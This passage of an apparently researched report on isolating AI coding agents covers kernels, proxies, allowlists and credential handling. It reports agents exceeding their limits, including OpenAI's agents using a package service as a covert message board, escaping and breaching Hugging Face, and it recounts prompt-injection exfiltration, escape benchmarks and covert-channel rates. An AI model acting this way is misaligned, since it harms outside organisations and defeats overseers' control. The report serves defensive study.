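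gVisor's documentation calls VMs the gold standard of isolation but warns against assuming that any VM is safer than gVisor. Its reason is that device code can be more complicated than a simple system call, and that the monitor often runs with no sandbox of its own. Both points apply much more to a full QEMU machine than to Firecracker, which has few devices and runs inside a small sandbox. The choice of monitor and its configuration therefore matter at least as much as whether the boundary is a VM.

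### WebAssembly and JavaScript isolates

A language runtime is a program that runs code written for a particular language or instruction format. WebAssembly is an instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and many other languages. A WebAssembly runtime gives each program one block of memory, with addresses starting at zero. If the program tries to read or write past the end of the block, the runtime stops it.

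The program also can't jump to an arbitrary address. It can call only its own functions and those the host provides, and the format has no instruction for a system call. Access to outside resources is therefore denied by default. If the host provides no function for opening files, the program has no way to open one.

JavaScript isolates do something similar for one language. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, can run many isolates in one process, each with its own memory and objects. JavaScript code cannot refer to a memory address, and the language itself has no operations for files or networks. Any such operations come from the browser or server. Because isolates share a process, a new one needs far fewer resources than a new kernel.

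The protection is only as good as the runtime. Most runtimes translate the program into machine code for speed, and if the translator wrongly leaves out a check, the program may be able to read or change the whole process's memory. A function that the host gives the program can also have a flaw or allow too much. Spectre is a particular problem because secrets may be in the same process as the hostile code, which is why Chrome puts different websites in different processes.

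Agache and colleagues rejected language runtimes for AWS because its customers upload programs in any language. Coding agents present the same difficulty. Before `analyse.py` can run in WebAssembly, someone has to compile the Python interpreter to WebAssembly, along with any library it uses that contains C code. Ordinary copies of Git, compilers and package managers won't run. Language runtimes therefore suit an agent that writes short, self-contained functions better than one that works on a whole project. *SideKernel* found two agent tools that use them, Capsule (WebAssembly) and pctx (V8 isolates).

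### Reading one file in four sandboxes

Suppose `analyse.py` reads the sales file, which all four sandboxes allow.

- In a plain container, Python's request goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel checks it against the container's limits, finds the file and copies the contents to the script.
- In gVisor, the Sentry receives the request and looks up the name in its own file tree. Either the Gofer opens the file on the host and passes it back, or the Sentry opens it inside a folder that the Gofer has supplied. The Sentry then makes its own read request to the host's kernel and gives the script the result.
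- In a Firecracker microVM, the guest kernel works out which blocks of its virtual disk hold the file. It asks the emulated disk for those blocks, and Firecracker reads them from a large file on the host that stores the entire virtual disk. Firecracker never sees the name of the sales file. The guest kernel can keep a copy in memory, so a second read may not involve the host.
- In WebAssembly, the Python interpreter calls a file-opening function that the host has handed in. The runtime checks that the file is in a permitted folder, opens it with an ordinary system call and copies the contents into the program's block of memory.

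The host's kernel reads the disk in all four cases. In the container, the script controls every detail of the request the kernel receives, so it can send a malformed one to try to trigger a flaw. In the other three, trusted software writes the request, and the script can influence it only indirectly.

| Sandbox | What an attacker has to defeat to reach the host |
|---|---|
| Plain container | One flaw in the parts of the host's kernel that the container can use, or a mistake in the container's setup |
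| gVisor | The Sentry, and then the host's kernel through the few calls open to the Sentry |
| Firecracker microVM | The monitor and then the sandbox around it, or KVM alone |
| WebAssembly | The runtime or a function that the host handed in, and then any operating-system sandbox around the runtime |

The number of barriers in a table row doesn't measure how hard each one is to break. A single flaw in KVM may be enough to escape, for instance, but KVM is much smaller than the rest of the kernel. The table also applies only when the thing worth stealing is outside the sandbox. If the SSH key is in a folder that the sandbox shares, the script can read it in all four cases without exploiting anything.

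### Start-up time and memory

AWS wanted to run thousands of customers' programs on one server, so it needed microVMs that start quickly and use little extra memory. According to the 2020 paper, Firecracker started running the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds, added less than 5 MB of memory per microVM and could create up to 150 microVMs per second on one server.

An undated copy of Firecracker's specification gives these limits for a microVM with two virtual processors, 256 MiB of memory and a Linux kernel tuned for Firecracker. The 125 milliseconds cover the time from the command that starts the microVM to the start of the guest's first program. Starting Firecracker itself typically takes another 12 milliseconds and can take up to 60. These times don't include loading Python and its libraries.

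*Firecracker* (2021), a January blog post that quotes the same start-up limit, gives a more practical figure. The goal was to give visitors to a website their own machine at the click of a button. A rented cloud server had taken about a minute to start, while Firecracker started a fairly large Ubuntu system in less than a second.

The 5 MB doesn't include the guest's own memory. A thousand microVMs of the specified size would add about 5 GB of overhead, but their guests could use about another 250 GB. gVisor doesn't reserve a fixed amount of memory for each sandbox, since the Sentry can request memory from the host and return it while the program runs.

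Newer figures are less informative because the companies give fewer details. Pei and Block (2026), in *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes*, describe a Google demonstration in July 2026 that started, used and stopped 1,000 sandboxes with an average delay of 500 milliseconds. They don't specify the hardware or the kind of boundary the sandboxes use. Tencent's newer product, Cube Sandbox, gives each sandbox a separate kernel. Claw Times, an AI news site, relayed Tencent's undated claim that the average start time was 67 milliseconds with 50 sandboxes starting at once. Tencent prepares resources in advance and copies saved machines, so this figure isn't comparable with the time needed to start a kernel from scratch.

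A half-second delay at the start of a session is hardly noticeable to one developer using one agent, but such delays add up when a company trains an agent by having it attempt huge numbers of tasks. *NitroBox*, a 2026 paper on faster sandboxes, cites evidence that creating, running and resetting containers takes up an important part of that process.

### What the major services use

Anthropic uses different boundaries for different products. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs users' code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Cowork, a desktop product for general office work, runs code in a full VM on the user's computer. Anthropic chose the VM because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands, so the limits had to hold without their help.

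The VM caused problems that a benchmark wouldn't show. At first the agent ran inside it, so Cowork stopped working altogether if the VM failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent outside, so that only the code it executes runs in the VM. Companies also complained that their security software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity, couldn't detect what happened inside the VM.

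Tencent's engineers chose gVisor for training partly because it works inside ordinary rented VMs. They say microVMs have to run directly on physical servers, which costs more. Several other services for AI-written code have adopted gVisor. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, describes running such code in gVisor containers on Google's Kubernetes service. Anyscale uses gVisor for the sandboxes in Ray, its software for spreading work over many machines. Modal, which rents sandboxes for AI agents, says it uses either VMs or gVisor.

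Alibaba Cloud's *Agent Sandbox* offered microVM-level isolation in a public test version as of April 2026. AWS runs Lambda and Fargate on Firecracker, though it built those services for customers' code in general. According to *SideKernel*, the agent-sandbox services E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use microVMs.

None of the services that disclose how they isolate code relies on a plain container. They run code for many customers on shared machines, where an escape could expose other customers' data. Tools that run on a developer's own laptop, such as Claude Code and Codex, still usually use a sandbox that shares the host's kernel.

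### SideKernel

*SideKernel*, a 2026 practicum project at Georgia Tech, runs code in a microVM on the developer's Mac. Typing `sidekernel` in a project folder starts a small Linux VM that shares only that folder with the Mac. It uses Apple's virtualisation software and a reduced Linux kernel from Kata Containers. `analyse.py` could read the sales file but not the SSH key, unless the user had started SideKernel from the home directory and so shared everything in it.

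The design gives up some protection for convenience. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared folder. If the agent opens a network port inside the VM, SideKernel automatically makes that port available on the Mac, which a malicious agent could abuse. The guest runs Linux, so developers can't use it to test native Mac applications.

The paper compares SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tasks, such as pasting an image into the agent's session or keeping installed software after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each managed 19, and the other three 12 each. The author chose and scored the tasks. The tests didn't measure speed, memory use or resistance to attack, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. The case for its safety therefore rests on the general strength of microVMs.

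The author also surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of these agent users, 26 (38%) said they currently used an isolated environment for their agents, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. He recruited respondents through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech forums. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so he expects isolated environments to be less common among developers in general.

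The 38% figure could also be too low. Seven of the 35 people who had never used an isolated environment said one reason was that their coding agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If all seven had that sandbox turned on, nearly half of the agent users were running some kind of sandbox. But some of the seven may have been wrong to think they were protected, since 59 of the 68 agent users used Claude Code, which leaves its sandbox off by default.

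Of the 35, 21 said they had never considered using an isolated environment. Speed doesn't seem to have been a major obstacle for the 33 current and former users, only 4 of whom complained that their sandbox was slow. Eight had trouble with networking, and eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again.

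## How are networks, files and credentials restricted?

In a microVM, `analyse.py` would have great difficulty reaching the host's kernel. But the script still needs the sales file, and most coding work also needs packages from the internet, a code repository or a database. Someone has to deliberately open the sandbox for each of these. A program can send data out through such an opening without exploiting any flaw, so a stronger kernel boundary doesn't prevent it.

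NVIDIA's in-house attackers rank their advice accordingly. They consider three controls mandatory:

- no network connections except to known-good destinations
- no writes outside the project folder
- no writes to configuration files, wherever those are

NVIDIA recommends but does not require using a separate kernel, blocking reads outside the project, running the whole code editor inside the sandbox and keeping secrets away from the agent. It bases this ranking on its team's experience with prompt injection and gives no figures. The ranking makes sense for a developer's laptop, but a service that runs many customers' code on shared machines also needs the separate kernel. Making the block on reads optional leaves the same weakness as Claude Code's defaults, under which only the network rules protect the SSH key.

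### Proxies and allowlists

Egress control limits what a sandbox may contact over the network. A firewall can enforce a list of numerical addresses, but Podala Narasimha points out that outside services go by name and their addresses change. Addresses also reveal little about purpose. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents' system calls, explains that installing a package and stealing data look the same at the kernel level, because both are connections to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

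Most agent sandboxes therefore send traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on behalf of the programs inside. In Claude Code's sandbox, `analyse.py` can reach the network only through the proxy. When it tries to connect to the attacker's server, the proxy checks the server's name against an allowlist, which starts out empty. Because the name isn't on the list, the connection waits for approval or, under a stricter setting, is refused. According to Anthropic, tools that ignore the proxy, such as most database drivers, can't connect even to permitted servers. This is inconvenient, but it blocks traffic that the proxy can't check.

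By default, this proxy checks only the site's name, which the program in the sandbox supplies. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the rest. Anthropic warns that hostile code can sometimes present a permitted name and reach a different site. Docker gives the same warning about its own agent sandboxes and calls the problem inherent to this kind of proxying.

A proxy can also decrypt traffic to apply rules to individual requests, then encrypt it again before passing it on. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training an AI model by reinforcement learning, describes rules based on the site, path and type of request, with a final rule that refuses everything else. These rules let sandboxes for machine-learning tasks download packages and models, but not datasets.

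Programs inside the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real server's, which takes some work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes having to install the certificate in several places and configure common package managers to use it. A decrypting proxy also handles every password and file that passes through it in readable form, so a flaw in it could be serious.

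An allowlist can be so long that few people could say what every site on it lets a visitor do. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in locked-down environments, uses a general developer's list of 205 domains, adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web, for every task. The Beam developers reduced this problem by sending package requests to internal copies of the public registries, although some traffic still went to outside services.

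Permissions can also last longer than they are needed. Rashidi lists software that checks an authorisation once and then treats it as valid forever among four root causes of the problems in the 39 surveyed papers. *Avalon-M1*'s sandboxes may need wide access during setup and much less once the agent starts. The agent's rules take effect only after the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old ones. Claude Code's ordinary prompt is looser, because answering "Yes" keeps the site open for the rest of the session. NVIDIA considers this pattern inadequate for connections that would otherwise break the rules. In the mode with an automated reviewer, approval covers only one command.

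### Name lookups

Connecting to a server by name requires looking up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), and the lookup itself can leak data. The request travels to a server run for the domain's owner, so that server receives any text the program put in the name. `analyse.py` could in principle send out the SSH key this way without connecting to the attacker's site.

NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated, trusted servers. That isn't enough if a trusted server forwards every request, so the server must also refuse unfamiliar names. In Claude Code's sandbox, ordinary DNS lookups can't leave the sandbox, and the proxy looks up a name only after finding it on the allowlist.

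A permitted domain name can also resolve to an unexpected address, such as that of the user's own machine or an internal service that cloud providers use to issue credentials. Recent versions of Claude Code's proxy refuse a name that resolves only to such local addresses. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier versions connected to whatever address the name resolved to.

### What an allowlist entry grants

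In the staged attack at Anthropic described earlier, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions in the environment could have stopped it, either a network rule that blocked the address or a file rule that kept the credentials out of reach. It adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

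The conclusion is convincing, because no sensible allowlist would include an attacker's arbitrary address. But Anthropic doesn't report repeating the exercise with those controls on. The 25 runs also used a single prompt, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed in general.

In the other case, the data went to a permitted destination. Claude Cowork, the desktop product that runs code in a VM, needs Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, so the API was on its allowlist. An attacker's file in the user's working folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Nothing in the VM had failed, and the proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

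The security firm PromptArmor documented a leak of this kind two days after Cowork's preview release, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. The article adds that the underlying weakness was known before Cowork existed, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's description of the case as a risk it had missed.

The company now describes each allowlist entry as a grant of every function reachable at that destination, whereas it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. If the running example's allowlist includes a code-hosting site, `analyse.py` can download a library from the site and can also upload the SSH key to the attacker's account there. A check on the site's name permits both. Allowing only downloads would stop the theft, but it would also prevent the agent from publishing finished work. If a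 developer wants the agent to do that, the rule has to specify whose account may receive the data.

Anthropic's fix for Cowork is a second proxy inside the VM, which intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the token issued for that session. Files can therefore no longer be uploaded to someone else's account using a different key. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

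The check has to happen inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. This means a program that took over the guest kernel could presumably interfere with the proxy, but Cowork has other limits outside the guest that would remain in force.

Anthropic also concludes that companies should be wary of security components they build themselves, because seccomp, gVisor and the hypervisors held up across its products while its custom proxy failed. Mature components have survived more attacks, but this failure is weak evidence against custom ones. The proxy correctly enforced a rule that permitted too much, so a well-tested commercial proxy with the same rule would also have let the files through.

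A permitted service also has its own network access. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) warns that a program that takes over such a service gains access to everything the service can contact, as happened when OpenAI's agents escaped through a package server in July 2026. GitLab suggests blocking administrative functions that downloads don't need and letting the package server contact only the registries it serves. It also advises operators to secure any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if that service faced the public internet.

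These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, compared seven frameworks for testing coding agents with one of their own. None fully prevents an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to contact. The industry group CoSAI (2026) advises treating every permitted channel as a possible exit, including the connection to the AI model itself. An agent needs that connection if its model runs elsewhere.

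### Mounts, links and the gap after a check

A mount makes a folder from the host appear inside the sandbox. Cowork's mounts can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. A read-only mount is enough for `analyse.py`, which only needs to read the sales figures and print the averages. If the script has to save a report in the same folder, a no-delete mount stops it from deleting the sales file, but presumably not from overwriting the figures.

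Read-only access still exposes everything in the folder, and project folders often contain passwords or access tokens in settings files. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment suggests copying only the files the agent needs. It also describes overlay file systems, which leave the original files unchanged and store the program's edits in a separate layer. The user can inspect the edits and apply or discard them. This protects the sales file even from a script with write access, as long as somebody reviews the edits before applying them.

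Symbolic links can get around rules that restrict a program to certain folders. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file or folder, and most software follows it automatically. Suppose a service outside the sandbox fetches files for `analyse.py` and checks that each requested path begins with the project folder. The script could create a link inside the project that points to the SSH key. The link's path would pass the check, and the service would fetch the key. Cowork's developers found that the software has to follow the link first and then check the location of the file it leads to.

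Even then, the script could request an ordinary file and replace it with a link after the service approves the path but before the service opens the file. The same kind of race makes naive system-call supervisors unsafe. The service can prevent this by opening the file first and then checking what it opened, or by relying on a kernel control such as Landlock.

Agents have a slower version of the problem. An agent may read a file or web page, spend a minute deciding what to do and then act on contents that have since changed. Rashidi describes *Mind the Gap*, which built 66 tasks to test for this. The study rewrote prompts, monitored files and pages for changes, and merged tools to shorten the time between checking and acting. Together these measures reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. This is much weaker protection than a kernel can offer for a single file access.

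### Files that outside software trusts

A sandboxed program can also cause harm by writing to a file it is allowed to change. Code editors, Git and build tools start programs specified by files in the project folder, and these tools usually run outside the sandbox. If `analyse.py` can change one of those files, it might cause an editor to start a harmful program later. That program would run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so it could read the SSH key and upload it.

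Researchers at the company Pillar Security found this repeatedly in 2026. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report seven cases across four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case the agent didn't have to break the sandbox. The researchers describe four kinds of failure:

- a sandbox that allowed everything except a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete
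- project settings that other software treated as instructions to run something
- commands that a tool approved by name, although their options could make them do something harmful
- privileged background services outside the sandbox that would act on the agent's behalf

Pillar lists five of the seven as fixed. Google gave the two in Antigravity a lower rating because an attacker would first have to deceive the user or get them to trust a malicious project. That requirement makes the attack harder, but developers often open strangers' projects. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handover between an agent and other software, so it benefits from making the problem look large. Still, the vendors' fixes confirm that most of the cases were genuine.

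Claude Code had a related weakness that required no action by the agent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest one, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings at start-up and ran a command from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading these settings until the user has answered.

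Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing such files. No permission rule can exempt a file, although turning off file isolation altogether removes the block. NVIDIA wants the same protection for all configuration files of this kind, with no option for the user to approve an exception in the editor. But these protections list what is prohibited inside an otherwise writable folder, an approach Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

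Running the editor and its helpers inside the sandbox is safer, because a planted file then gives no extra access. Pillar's chief executive, Ziv Karliner, argues in a commentary for SC Media that the boundary has to include every system that can act on the agent's output. Taken literally, this would include the colleague who downloads the finished project and the server that builds it. Somebody will eventually run the agent's code with real privileges, so a person or a tool has to review it at some point.

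### Credentials the code never holds

Anthropic recommends keeping credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox, so the program inside never has them and can't leak them. The program sends its request without a credential. The proxy checks the destination, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the answer to the program.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare. An audit had found credentials scattered across start-up scripts, project files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The new design moves them all into a separate container that runs next to each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through that container but can't copy the credentials. The container also limits the number, size and destinations of the agent's requests.

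The attacker can still misuse a key while the agent is running. If the key permits deleting a database, the proxy will attach the key to a deletion request unless a rule forbids that request. The key therefore needs narrow permissions. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the VM a single-session token with reduced permissions. This token can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

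*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes how to test such an arrangement from inside the sandbox. The test looks for the credential in places where programs usually find one, including 12 well-known file locations. It also sends requests to services that return a copy of whatever they receive. If the proxy had attached the credential to a request for the wrong destination, the credential would appear in the copy. Finally, the test checks whether the sandbox has its own cloud identity that could be used in place of the credential. These probes can catch common mistakes, but they can't prove that no other path to the credential exists.

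Claude Code can apply the idea on a developer's own machine by "masking" a credential. The sandboxed program receives a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value when a request leaves. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, which is still an experimental setting. Anthropic describes two defaults that can expose the credential. The proxy will send the real value to any site on the allowlist unless the user names specific sites. And if the user masks only part of a file but the search pattern for the secret finds nothing, programs in the sandbox can read the real file, unless the user chooses a stricter option that blocks it.

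Blocking the SSH key can break a legitimate task, because on Linux, Git may need to read the key file inside the sandbox to connect to a repository over SSH. Git can instead connect over HTTPS with a masked token. The sandbox can then block the key, and `analyse.py` would find no usable key to upload. The sales figures can't be withheld in this way, because the script has to read them to calculate their average.

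### Lampson's confinement problem

The risk that a program will leak data it is allowed to read is much older than AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service might do its job badly, or it might secretly send the data to the service's owner. Bad results give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves none. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

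He sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The service can write the data somewhere its owner can later read it, such as in a file. It can hide the data in a legitimate message to its owner, such as the bill for the service. Or it can use a covert channel, which is something not meant to carry information. For instance, one program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine while another measures how fast the system responds, reading a slow period as 1 and a fast one as 0.

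Complete isolation would prevent all of these, but Lampson considered it impractical because a useful program has to call other software. He proposed instead that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. Pillar's cases violated a similar rule, since the confined agent influenced unconfined software through files instead of calls.

For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed "masking", a different idea from Claude Code's feature of the same name. The customer, not the service, must determine everything that goes into the channel. For example, a bill calculated from a published price list can't carry a hidden message. Anthropic's fix for Cowork applies a small part of this idea, because the session now determines which account receives the files, but not what is in them.

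Even the result of a calculation can carry hidden data. Suppose `analyse.py` is allowed to return only twelve monthly averages, but can choose the last two digits of each without anyone noticing. Each pair of digits has 100 possible values, so it holds about 6.6 bits, and twelve pairs hold about 80. Four runs would be enough to leak a 256-bit key to an attacker who could see the averages.

Covert channels are often slow, and Lampson suggested limiting their speed as an easier alternative to closing them. This helps more when the secret is large. At 10 bits per second, a 256-bit key leaks in 25.6 seconds, while a one-megabyte sales file takes more than nine days. Even at one bit per minute, the key would leak in a little over four hours. Speed limits can therefore protect large collections of data reasonably well, but they do little for keys, which is another reason to keep keys out of the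 sandbox.

Closing covert channels completely may require deliberately slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity to hide the real pattern. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner argued in a 1975 reply that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably. He now looks too optimistic about legitimate channels. The bill in Lampson's example could carry a few dozen bits, whereas a permitted web service can carry a whole folder of files, as it did in Cowork.

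A covert channel also needs a receiver that can observe the machine. On a personal laptop, the receiver would usually be another hostile program already running outside the sandbox, which could probably read the SSH key directly. The risk is more realistic on shared servers, where the receiver could be another customer's program.

### What isolation hides from defenders

Isolating a program in a VM can also block security software from monitoring it, which Cowork's corporate customers complained about. Anthropic now lets administrators export logs of activity inside the VM, but it concedes that reading them afterwards does not replace live monitoring.

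A proxy can restore some visibility, because all permitted traffic passes through it. CoSAI recommends setting alerts for blocked connections and name lookups, and keeping the records where the agent can't change them. Such an alert would be triggered if `analyse.py` tried to contact an unknown server. It would not have been triggered by the Cowork leak, because the proxy blocked nothing, and the log would have shown an ordinary upload to Anthropic's own service.

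## Have sandboxes held against capable AI agents?

Early evidence came from isolated cases. During a security test in 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 model found Docker's background service left exposed on the test machine and used it to read protected files. In 2026, researchers began testing more systematically whether agents could escape. The same year, AI companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

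### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container scenarios. The researchers came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. They published their first results in March 2026.

In each scenario, an agent has a command line inside a container with a deliberate weakness. The researchers tell it to escape without naming the weakness. It succeeds if it reads a "flag", a line of secret text in a file on the host. The host is itself a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container still can't reach the researchers' real computers.

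The weaknesses fall into three layers:

- **Orchestration (4 scenarios).** Kubernetes, which manages the containers, has a flaw or gives the container too much control.
- **Runtime (8 scenarios).** Someone has given the container a dangerous privilege, such as access to Docker's service, or the program that starts containers has a flaw.
- **Kernel (6 scenarios).** The host's kernel has a flaw, or the container can see and interfere with the host's processes.

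The first round covered nine models, with five runs per scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens per run. (A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.) OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped nearly every time in the six easiest scenarios, which would take a security professional less than half an hour. Both escaped in 40% of runs in the seven scenarios of medium difficulty, and neither escaped in the five hardest. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% of runs and the open model GPT-OSS-120B at 16%.

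The easy scenarios reproduce mistakes that developers make, often while building a quick prototype. A developer who makes one should assume that a capable agent can find it.

GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5, escaped in only 27% of runs, but it may have been at least as skilled. In 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its budget, and in many runs it refused to continue without proof of authorisation. The benchmark therefore measures willingness as well as ability, so a low score doesn't show that the container was strong.

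The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the token budget. Many runs cost around a dollar, so an attacker could easily afford to try again or let an agent work longer. An agent's failure at one budget is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox would hold at a higher one.

Marchand and colleagues also gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 hints that named the weakness. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hints greatly sped up both models, which suggests that without them the models spent much of their early effort finding the weakness. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers guess that exploring without a hint gave GPT-5 a better understanding of its surroundings. Two models are too few to say how much such knowledge usually helps. The hints also identified a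 specific flaw, which is far more than an attacker learns from a description of how a sandbox works.

During development, models found four escape routes that the team hadn't planned. Two relied on default login details that were still active on the virtual machine, and the other two on a different kernel flaw from the intended one. The team closed all four, but even specialists building an escape test had left openings they didn't know about.

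### Results from newer models

Newer models made the first results out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues tested these models with 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario, including the five that neither GPT-5 nor Opus 4.5 had escaped.

The paper contrasts this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, but the comparison exaggerates the change. The 100% is the share of scenarios that Mythos Preview solved in at least one of five runs, whereas the 56% is the share of individual runs in which Opus 4.5 succeeded. Opus 4.5 also had a smaller budget. Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 of 90 individual runs, or 84%. Elsewhere, the paper gives a conflicting figure of 49% for Opus 4.5. The difference may come from leaving out 13 Opus 4.5 runs that were interrupted by errors.

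In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the sandbox stopped responding, usually because the agent crashed it while trying an exploit. The researchers counted crashes as failures because, in real use, a crash would attract attention and stop the agent.

Every scenario in the benchmark used a documented weakness with a working exploit, because a fixed set of known weaknesses makes models easier to compare. The benchmark therefore did not test whether agents could escape by finding new flaws, which OpenAI's agents did in July. It also excluded escapes from virtual machines, which a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits tested in August.

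A third limit remains, because every container had a weakness that the researchers had put there, and nobody was monitoring the agent. The success rates therefore don't show how often an agent would escape from a well-configured, fully updated and monitored container. Even so, Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat a plain Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends running the container inside a virtual machine as a bare minimum.

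### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. It published a technical report on the incident in August.

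Each run had its own container, with no direct internet access. Agents installed software through JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network and that could fetch packages from outside. Agents in many runs used the same service and the same login. A flaw in the service could therefore connect them to the internet, and they could use the service to contact one another.

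The trouble began on 8 May, two months before the breach, when an agent in ordinary training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

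OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, but advised that the run didn't have to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before.
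- On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the service, staff discovered that agents had administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw they knew about and removed the shared login from new runs. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The rebuilt service still linked the agents to the outside, and they used it to reach the internet again within two days of its return.

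On 9 July, an agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out by exploiting the package service, which it was permitted to reach.

Agents in several runs then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tests. They exploited flaws in its systems and used login details that its users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live systems, gained root access to at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters of machines.

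On 19 July, agents also escaped from a container inside OpenAI through a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel. SandboxEscapeBench tests this kind of escape, but this one happened in a working research system. Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day. An alert about unusual account activity finally led staff to stop the tests. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

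### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI soon required all workloads in this research environment to run in microVMs and at first blocked all their outbound connections. It cut off their access to the package service and later removed the service from the environment.

The microVMs protect the host's kernel, and removing the package service closed the route the agents had used to reach the internet. OpenAI has since described two independent sets of network controls for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines, so that a single failure shouldn't let an agent out.

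OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which checks models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but staff had already received warnings and let the tests continue or restart. The extra alerts may matter less than OpenAI's new rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

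### Misconfigured test networks at Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Each case involved a different organisation.

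According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026), six of the 141,006 runs audited were involved in the three incidents. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player attacks practice systems to find hidden text. An outside company, Irregular, provided the environments. Mistakes in routing outgoing network traffic had left a path to the public internet.

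Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but most of those runs may have had no open path, so this isn't an escape rate. If only a few hundred had one, the chance that an agent would use it was far higher. The agents had instructions to attack systems, and a routing mistake let them reach real ones, so the incidents don't show that any isolation software failed.

### The Trail of Bits test

A researcher at Trail of Bits tried a stronger boundary in August 2026. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an experiment with GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The agent had to read a flag file on the host of an ordinary virtual machine, which used KVM and the large general-purpose monitor QEMU. The test had three rounds:

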